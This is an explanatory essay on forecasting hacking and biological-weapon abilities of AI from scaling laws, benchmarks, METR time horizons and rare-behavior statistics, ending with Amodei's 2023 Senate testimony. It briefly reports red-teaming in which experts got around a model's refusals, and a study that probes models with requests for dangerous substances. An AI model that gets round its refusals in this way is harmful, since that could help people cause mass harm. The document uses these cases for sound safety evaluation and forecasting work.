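# Forecasting dangerous AI abilities from scaling curves: the track record in hacking and biology

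## What scaling curves show and how a forecast is read from them

A scaling curve is a graph of how AI models' performance changes as developers use more computing power on them, or as the years pass. Many of these curves are smooth, and forecasters extend them past the last measured point to estimate when models will be able to do something they cannot do yet. Breaking into computer systems and helping someone make a biological weapon get special attention because of the harm they could cause, and companies and governments would like some warning before a model can do either.

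Scaling curves plot prediction error, test scores, or the length of task a model can finish. None of these measures danger directly, so a forecaster has to infer the risk of a breached hospital network or a released pathogen from one of them, and much of the room for error is in that inference.

### Compute, loss and the power law

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²³ calculations. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company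 xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. If that probability were 0.1, the loss would be 2.3.

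Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, when they divided the compute well between model size and text, loss followed a simple formula:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. A formula of this kind, fitted to measurements, is called a scaling law. This one is a power law, meaning that multiplying the compute by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion. Because the exponent is small, even a modest reduction in loss takes a large increase in compute. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and a thousand times the compute cuts it by 29%, since 1000^(−0.05) is about 0.71. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

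The formula is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, which makes it tempting to extend. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the line over eight orders of magnitude of compute. They also wrote that they had no solid theory of why it held, and that it had to level off somewhere because nobody can predict human text perfectly. Their equations began to contradict each other at roughly 9 × 10²³ calculations, give or take a factor of ten. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but DeepMind was training models with close to that much compute about two years later.

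Later versions of the formula add a floor below which loss cannot fall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope differs between experimental settings.

### What Chinchilla corrected

Kaplan and colleagues also used their fits to advise developers on how to divide compute between model size and training text. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice over the next two years, building models of up to 530 billion parameters and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

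Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found instead that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the compute. They traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is during training. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule for every run, regardless of length, which made training on less text look less effective than it could be. Many of the earlier models were also too small to show a slight bend in the curve.

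The fit that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed separates the sources of error:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. If a developer increases N but not D, the third term soon accounts for most of the loss above E.

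DeepMind then tested the claim by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its existing 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly everything DeepMind measured. So a scaling law describes a training recipe as well as an amount of compute. Anyone who had extended the 2020 line to Gopher's compute budget would have predicted the loss of a model built the 2020 way, even though the same compute could produce a better one.

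### Three plots that are easy to confuse

The plot of loss against compute is the cleanest of the three in common use, because one laboratory can train a series of models that differ in little except scale.

The curve of test score against compute is messier. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score models. MMLU, for example, has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25% and human experts average about 90%. A score cannot go below guessing or above 100%, so the curve has to flatten at both ends, and it tends to rise in an S shape. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives an idealised account of why. L here is the loss above the floor, so the chance of getting one token right is about e^(−L). If an answer needs T correct tokens in a row, the chance of getting it right is about e^(−LT).

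Suppose T is 100. At a loss of 0.1 above the floor, the model almost never succeeds (0.005%). Cutting that gap tenfold, to 0.01, raises the success rate to 37%, and another tenfold cut, to 0.001, raises it to 90%. Real tasks are less strict, since a model can often recover from a wrong token, but the arithmetic explains how loss can fall smoothly while an ability is emergent, meaning that it seems absent in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones.

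At the flat top of the S, scores are so near a benchmark's maximum that the benchmark no longer separates models. This is called saturation, and it can hide large improvements. In a job with many steps that must all succeed, going from 98% to 99% success per step doubles the number of steps a model can complete before its chance of getting them all right drops to one half, from about 34 to about 69.

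Most public forecasts plot ability against calendar date. Each point is a model, placed at its release date, and compute is not shown. A straight line on this plot combines the effects of everything developers did between one model and the next, as they spent more money, bought better chips and found better methods. Forecasters who extend the line assume that developers will keep doing all of this at the same pace.

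Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at five times a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have been rising 3.5 times a year, while the amount of computing a dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Together, these rates multiply to a little over five times a year.

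Training compute may not be able to keep growing this fast. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months by around 2027, beyond which extending them makes little economic sense. Developers could use more chips at once, but the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year. If that rate and the growth rate of training compute both hold, the largest training runs will need a growing share of the world's chips.

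### Time horizons and doubling times

To draw a line through models as far apart as those of 2019 and 2026, one needs a scale that does not saturate every year or two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?) and the hardest many hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran each AI model about eight times on every one, and fitted a curve to the results:

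P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is called its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task length in human expert time, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

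OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The same company's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Between them Kwa and colleagues found exponential growth, with a doubling time of 207 days and a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The forecasting formula follows directly:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is today's horizon, t is the time from now, and d is the doubling time in the same units as t. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured doubling times for hacking tasks in much the same way.

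The formula is very sensitive to d. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks and found three doubling times, depending on the year the fit starts. The table applies each doubling time to a model with a horizon of five hours, roughly that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025.

| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
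|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours | 66 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 34 hours | 238 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 86 hours | about 1,470 hours |

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Depending on the starting year chosen, the trend reaches that length in more than two years or in well under two. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a forecaster who now works at METR, describes forecasts that started from the same five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making the forecasts, the author already thought they were much too conservative.

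METR's tests could not have shown which row was right either. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and every forecast in the table is above 16 hours. Only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and it relied on estimates for the rest. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its full title.

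Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not be equally hard for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. In that analysis, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025. That may explain part of the faster growth in fits that begin in those years, and if so, the rows of the table with faster growth overstate future growth.

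Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%, though it doubled at about the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 14 months after earlier models reached 50%.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which better methods come from experiments that need compute. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. With OpenAI's own spending projections as input, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The result depends on assuming that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of new methods. If AI systems took over much of the research and labour mattered, the trend could speed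 up while compute growth slowed.

### From compute to harm

Forecasting danger from compute requires four inferences: from compute to loss, from loss to test scores, from test scores to performance on real tasks, and from that performance to harm. A forecast based on a plot of ability against date skips the first two inferences and instead assumes that growth will continue.

The step from compute to loss has the best evidence. A laboratory can check it by training small models and using them to predict a large model's loss before training it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023.

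Predicting a test score from loss is harder. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would keep producing better results on tasks that people care about, and they warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide what look like qualitative changes. A forecaster who has data only from the flat bottom of an S-curve can infer little about where the steep part begins.

A test score can overstate or understate how well a model would do on a real task. It can be too low if the elicitation is poor. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and extra computation that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. It includes a large enough token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write during an attempt. When METR ran the same tasks through different testing software, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. The intervals around the two estimates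 overlap widely, but METR compared the scores task by task and found a statistically significant difference.

A test can also overstate a model's ability. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, which is untrue of most work. Its human times come from people new to the code, and on a small set of METR's own software problems such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, a "two-hour" task might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes an exercise from the November update in which AI models designed new tests for AI. METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Hacking seems closer to the kind of task that favours models, since an exploit either works or fails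 and a computer can often check the result. Laboratory biology gives slower and less clear feedback.

The last inference, from real task to harm, has no fitted curve. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. A model that explains a procedure perfectly gives no uplift to someone who could have found an equally good explanation with a search engine. Even large uplift leads to harm only if someone wants to do the damage, gets what they need and gets past the defenders, who may be using the same models. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as a milestone partly because they could not rule out catastrophic harm from such a system, which leaves open how likely that harm is.

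### Judging a forecast

To mark a forecast right or wrong, a reader needs to know what its author predicted and by what date, whether the prediction came from a fitted trend or someone's judgement, what result would have counted as success, and how far off the prediction was and in which direction.

In an early example from 2021, 73 human forecasters predicted the best MMLU score that any model would have reached by certain dates. Their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. These forecasts could be checked against published scores because they gave exact quantities and dates. The forecasters relied on judgement, though they could look at past scores. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reported 67.6% for Chinchilla, so the June 2022 forecast was at least 10.5 points too low, and models passed the June 2023 figure at least 15 months early. *Forecasting*, a textbook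 chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes the same episode but names a different benchmark. It adds that the forecasters had rated a score that high extremely unlikely.

That forecast was wrong about a test, and it would be a mistake to count it as wrong about the world. Similarly, a high score on a biology exam does not confirm a prediction that AI will enable attacks by a certain year, and the absence of an attack does not refute a prediction about ability. Some forecasts name no threshold, so one can only say whether later evidence supports or weakens them.

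A large proportional error in time horizons often shifts a forecast date only modestly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, which would make a forecast wrong by about eight months at the 196-day doubling time, or three and a half months at the 89-day doubling time.

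## GPT-4 in 2023: the loss that was predicted and the abilities that were not

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also described how it had forecast parts of the model's performance from much smaller models. A training run of that size leaves little room for trial and error, so the company wanted methods whose full-scale results it could predict from small runs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts made before training finished, one of the model's final loss and one of its success at writing short programs.

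### Two forecasts from small training runs

For the loss, OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted this curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants. b is negative, and c is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. OpenAI measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training text. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results, and the curve closely matched the final loss.

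It is hard to say how closely the prediction matched GPT-4's actual loss. OpenAI reported "high accuracy" but gave no figure. Outsiders could not redo the calculation, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret and its graph shows the other models' compute only as fractions of GPT-4's.

The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short function in the programming language Python. Here the smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the fitted form was:

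−mean(ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. The mean is over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. If the left side is 2.3, the model solves a typical problem in the group about once in ten attempts. At 0.69 it succeeds about half the time, and at zero it always succeeds.

OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and a rate of one in a million takes a huge number of attempts to measure. It set aside the 15 hardest problems in HumanEval and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one in the published graph. It was almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

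Leaving out the hardest problems is a bigger drawback when forecasting dangerous abilities than when forecasting programming ability. If small models always fail at a task, this method can't predict when a larger one will succeed, and models often do fail every time before they can do anything dangerous. Neither forecast concerned hacking or biology, but OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various abilities before future training runs and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

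The same report has an example of a trend that would have badly misled a forecaster. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One task, hindsight neglect, describes a gamble and asks whether taking it was a good decision. For example, a man might accept a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5, and happen to win. The decision was still bad, and a model that judges it by the outcome gets the question wrong. Accuracy had been falling as models grew, so anyone who extended the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse, but it did far better. Jason Wei and other researchers had recently reported a similar reversal, so researchers knew such trends could reverse, but nobody had a curve that predicted the turning point.

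### Emergent abilities and how testers score them

Wei was already at the centre of an argument about sudden improvements. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain scale, then did much better. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict them.

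Many of Wei and colleagues' examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that hundreds of researchers had contributed. On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they were trained with about 2 × 10²² calculations, when scores jumped. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² calculations did no better than guessing on average, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Wei and colleagues added that better training data could lower these thresholds.

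Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example to follow. Its developers suspected the model's design and suggested a different architecture. Chinchilla also failed. Google then trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same design as GPT-3, with four to five times as much compute as Chinchilla. PaLM scored well above chance, even though the lack of improvement in earlier models had looked like evidence that scaling this design would not work.

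In 2023, the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps came from the scoring. If a test gives a point only when every token of a long answer is right, the score will rise abruptly even if the model improves steadily, as in the earlier 100-token example.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing scoring, performance showed the familiar jump as models grew. Counting the wrong digits in the same answers showed smooth improvement with size instead. The paper also repeated the all-or-nothing scoring with many more test questions and found that even the small models scored above chance. Those models had looked incapable because the original tests had too few questions to detect a success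 rate well below 1%.

For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. Apparent jumps occurred under at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 scoring methods. Two methods accounted for over 92% of the cases that others had labelled emergent. One gives a point only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the right option is the model's top choice. When the researchers replaced LaMDA's multiple-choice score with one based on the probability that the model gave each option, the jumps disappeared. They could also make image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough score.

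The arithmetic experiments show that a model's score can jump without a sudden change in the model itself. Wei and colleagues had found much the same thing a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and saw it improve in small models whose scores were flat. They also pointed out that this did not let anyone predict the scale at which the score would rise sharply. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went further than the evidence when it presented the result as grounds to "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed", referring to the concern about unpredictable abilities in larger models.

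The two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether to forecast the smooth measure or the abrupt one. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei said that for a task like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University noted that the Stanford researchers had not explained how to tell beforehand which scores would jump, or when, so the abilities remained unpredictable in that sense. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic thought some jumps remained even under continuous scores. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), similarly concludes that continuous scores smooth out some of the jumps but not all.

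### A task of ten steps

Suppose breaking into a computer network takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the model has the same chance of success at each step regardless of how the others went. Its chance of completing the break-in is then the chance per step raised to the tenth power.

| Success per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

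As the score for individual steps rises gradually from 80% to 99%, the model goes from usually failing to complete a break-in to usually succeeding, and most of that change comes after the step score passes 90%. An attacker may care only about completed break-ins (the right-hand column), because finishing nine steps out of ten can be worth nothing. The jump is real for that attacker, even though nothing inside the model changed abruptly.

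The per-step success rate is still better to extrapolate than the overall rate, provided that the forecaster can convert one into the other, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast for a ten-step task is 95% per step and the true rate is 90%, the overall forecast is 60% when the truth is 35%. Misjudging the number of steps causes a similar error, since at 95% per step a twenty-step break-in succeeds only 36% of the time.

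A low score is less reassuring if the attacker can try again. At 80% per step, a model has an 11% chance of completing a ten-step attack in one attempt, but a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If the first failure sets off an alarm that prevents further attempts, the chance stays at 11%. Real steps are also not independent, and a single hard step may defeat the model every time, however good it is at the other nine.

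In their idealised account, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate, for example by raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95%, takes about 90 times as much training compute. At the fivefold yearly growth in compute that Epoch AI has measured, this would take a little under three years if developers' methods stayed the same, but those methods have been improving too.

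### Attempts to predict test scores, 2024 and 2025

While that argument went on, other researchers tried to predict scores and counted how often they succeeded. Most of their models were small or are now obsolete, so the results are more useful for judging forecasting methods than for judging current systems.

According to Fogelson and colleagues, a 2024 study by Owen fitted S-shaped curves relating BIG-Bench and MMLU scores directly to training compute. Owen used published models from different developers, which gives a forecaster more data than any one laboratory's models would. But developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, and a single curve through all the models does not capture those differences.

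Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way around this. They collected the scores of 77 openly available models from 21 families on a range of common tests, and looked for a few underlying quantities that would account for most of the variation. Three were enough to explain about 97% of it, and the first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%. Their law has two parts:

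S = θ log C + ν

score = σ(β·S + α)

S is the list of three underlying abilities, and σ is again the logistic function. The constants θ and ν differ between model families because some families turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. The constants β and α depend on the task but not the family, so a forecaster can fit them on models from any family, including models whose compute is secret.

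To test the law, Ruan and colleagues fitted it on the 47 models with no more training compute than Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the other 30. The tests included four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. With enough models on the graph, the jumps were steep but smooth curves, and the law could often predict where the steep part would be, using models that scored only slightly above chance. Predictions from compute alone had much larger errors. Ruan and colleagues also registered their formulas in May 2024, and the formulas remained accurate when checked that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. In a separate test on AI agents, which act over many rounds instead of answering once, they predicted GPT-4's scores from weaker models.

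The method predicts a model's score on a hard task from the same model's scores on easier ones, so it works best once the model exists and someone has tested it. To forecast how next year's models will score, forecasters must first predict their general ability, and any error in that prediction carries over to the forecast.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) reported a less encouraging result in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They followed individual multiple-choice questions through each stage of scoring, for five model families and twelve benchmarks. On one science test used as an illustration, the log probability that a model gave to the correct answer was strongly correlated with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer with the wrong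 options, and it fell further when they marked each answer simply right or wrong.

To predict a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a forecaster has to predict the probability the model will give each wrong answer as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong one 1%, with the rest going to text that is not among the options. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%, and so get the question wrong despite giving the right answer twice the probability.

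This also qualifies the 2023 claim. In that work, a score based on probabilities made the jumps disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that the same kind of score did not restore the lost correlation with compute, so a smooth curve can still be hard to predict.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by how scores changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed too much noise or no trend.

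That figure is often useful as a warning, but it is not a failure rate for forecasts, because Lourie and colleagues neither made nor checked any predictions. They asked whether the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation. They counted tasks that followed a steep S-curve as unpredictable, although Ruan and colleagues had forecast several such tasks with some success. Their more worrying finding is that the trends depended on details of the experiments. Scores on a common-sense quiz went up and down as loss fell in one group's experiments, but followed a clean curve in another group's, which used a different number of answer options and made other small changes. In another case, which of two training texts looked better depended on the text researchers had used to measure loss.

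### What changed in 2026

Work published in 2026 has reduced prediction errors, mostly by extracting more information from weak models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted formula with a small neural network. The network predicts how a model's accuracy will develop from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its mean error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves. Both figures are averages over many tasks, so they can be low even if a method misses the few tasks on which scores jump.

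Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead estimated how well the best models do with a given amount of compute. They used scores from thousands of models to fit a curve that 98% of models should fall below. This is closer to what a safety forecaster wants than an average is, because the concern is what a skilled developer could get out of a model. To test the method, they fitted the curve to models from one period and counted how many models from the next period scored above it. On four of six benchmarks, including one of graduate-level science questions, the share above the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 2%.

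Mathematics was the clearest exception, because the best score for a given amount of training compute kept rising as newer models came out. Zhang and colleagues put that ceiling at 54% on a set of hard problems for a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations. Because the ceiling had risen, an earlier line would have overestimated the compute needed for a given score. They also checked only models within the range of compute that the line already covered, so their result tests whether a curve stays accurate over time and is little evidence about extending it to larger models.

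Even loss is harder to extrapolate than the GPT-4 result suggests. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to tiny models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, no law was visible. With 256, the law was accurate and held for a model of 268 million parameters, eight times the largest in the fit. But when they repeated the exercise with different random samples of runs, the fitted curves agreed near the data and spread far apart beyond it, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor, the constant c in OpenAI's formula. They advise trusting a scaling law near the points it was fitted to.

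The newest of these studies goes straight at the problem that made OpenAI set aside 15 programming tasks. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave weak models hints, so that even those that fail a test outright get a score above zero. They used three kinds of hint. They showed the model the opening part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden, or they let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. In every case they could turn the amount of help, H, up or down by small steps. Leaving out terms for a minimum and maximum score, the law is:

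accuracy = σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)

More help has much the same effect as more compute. The researchers fit the constants on small models at many levels of help, then set H to zero and C to the compute of the large model they want to predict.

They tested forecasting with hints on a series of models that share one training recipe, using school-level mathematics problems. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ calculations, they predicted the score of one trained with 10²³, which was 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. The gap in compute is a thousandfold, the same as in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast. Across all the model families and tests in the study, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method can be far off when it has only near-zero scores to work with. In one case, it predicted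 a score close to 100% on a mathematics competition where the true score was 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

van Adrichem and colleagues name dangerous abilities as one reason to want such forecasts, but they have not tested the method on any. It needs a worked solution to every problem. For hacking that seems feasible, and they suggest replaying part of a successful attack and letting the model finish it. In biology, a full set of correct solutions to the most worrying tasks would itself be dangerous to write down. Their main comparison also leaves out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, so it gives little idea of how often the method would raise a false alarm. And only one of their five model families was built for this sort of study. On that family, using a single training run at most sizes instead of several raised the average error from 3.3 points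 to 10.2.

### Forecasting from the number of queries

All of these curves concern what a larger or later model will be able to do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead asked what an existing model will do if enough people use it. A developer might test a model on a thousand requests before release, but users may then send it billions a day, so a harmful answer that never came up in testing can still come up after release.

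Their method starts from the fact that the same request can get different answers. A request for instructions to make a poison gas might meet with refusal 9,999 times and get a useful answer once. The researchers estimate that probability for each request in a small test set and look at the highest values. They call Q(n) the level that only one request in n reaches, which is roughly the success rate of the best request among n. They found that it follows:

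−ln Q(n) = K × n^(−s)

K and s are positive constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test. The formula has the same shape as the scaling law for loss, with the number of requests in place of compute. Suppose the best of 100 requests works once in 10,000 tries, and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000. The left side falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by 0.75. The formula then gives a success rate of about 0.6% for the best of 10,000 requests and 2% for the best of 100,000.

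To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, they came that close 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were enormous. A simpler statistical method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasting too low is the worse mistake for safety purposes, and the simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

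Unlike a curve over compute, which compares different models on the same test, this curve tracks a single model as the number of attempts grows. It can therefore forecast a leak from today's model, but not an ability that only a future model will have. The forecast also depends on later requests resembling those in the test, whereas a determined attacker would learn from each refusal and change tactics. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured how likely the model was to produce a particular sentence or keyword, such as the name of an ingredient, which falls far short of measuring uplift.

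## The 2023 Senate warning that AI could enable biological attacks within two to three years

On 25 July 2023, four months after OpenAI described how it had forecast GPT-4's loss, Dario Amodei applied similar reasoning to biological weapons. Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He had worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling-law study while at OpenAI, and he presented the warning as an extrapolation. The two to three years he gave have now passed.

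### What Amodei told the senators

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) groups the risks of AI by when Amodei expected them. He considered bias, privacy problems and misinformation to be present already or imminent, and highly autonomous systems that people might fail to control to be further off. The risk he put two to three years away was the misuse of models that had become much better at science and engineering, and he worried most about misuse in biology.

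Anthropic had just spent six months studying the risk of AI-enabled biological attacks with biosecurity experts. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei wrote that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the models expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that they would fill in all of those steps.

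His wording shifted over the afternoon. The written version of the warning applies only if nobody puts appropriate guardrails in place. He left that condition out when he spoke, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*. Under questioning, he said the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". When asked what Congress should do, he told it to target 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

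These forecasts differ because a substantial risk could mean one chance in five, while "likely" usually means better than even. It seems fairest to judge Amodei by the written version, since he had time to choose the words. That version gives a window from July 2025 to July 2026.

### The evidence behind the extrapolation

The numbers in the testimony are all about inputs. Amodei wrote that the number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of 5.7 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over the two to three years of the forecast.

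This part of the forecast has held up. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, which is well within the range that Amodei's two chip figures imply. If better algorithms count as extra compute, the 2020 scaling law predicts that a 32-fold increase in compute lowers loss by 16%, and an 8,000-fold increase lowers it by 36%. But nothing in the testimony shows how many of the missing steps in a biological attack a model could supply as its loss falls.

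The day after the hearing, Anthropic published a short account of the study, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning a model without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public version, and had learned to get around its refusals. They found that it gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers often in some areas but rarely in most. Anthropic judged that the added danger compared with internet access alone was "likely small today" but growing fairly fast.

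The closest thing to a scaling result is a remark that the models seemed more capable as they got larger. Anthropic said it had developed quantitative tests, but published no scores or graph and called the details highly sensitive.

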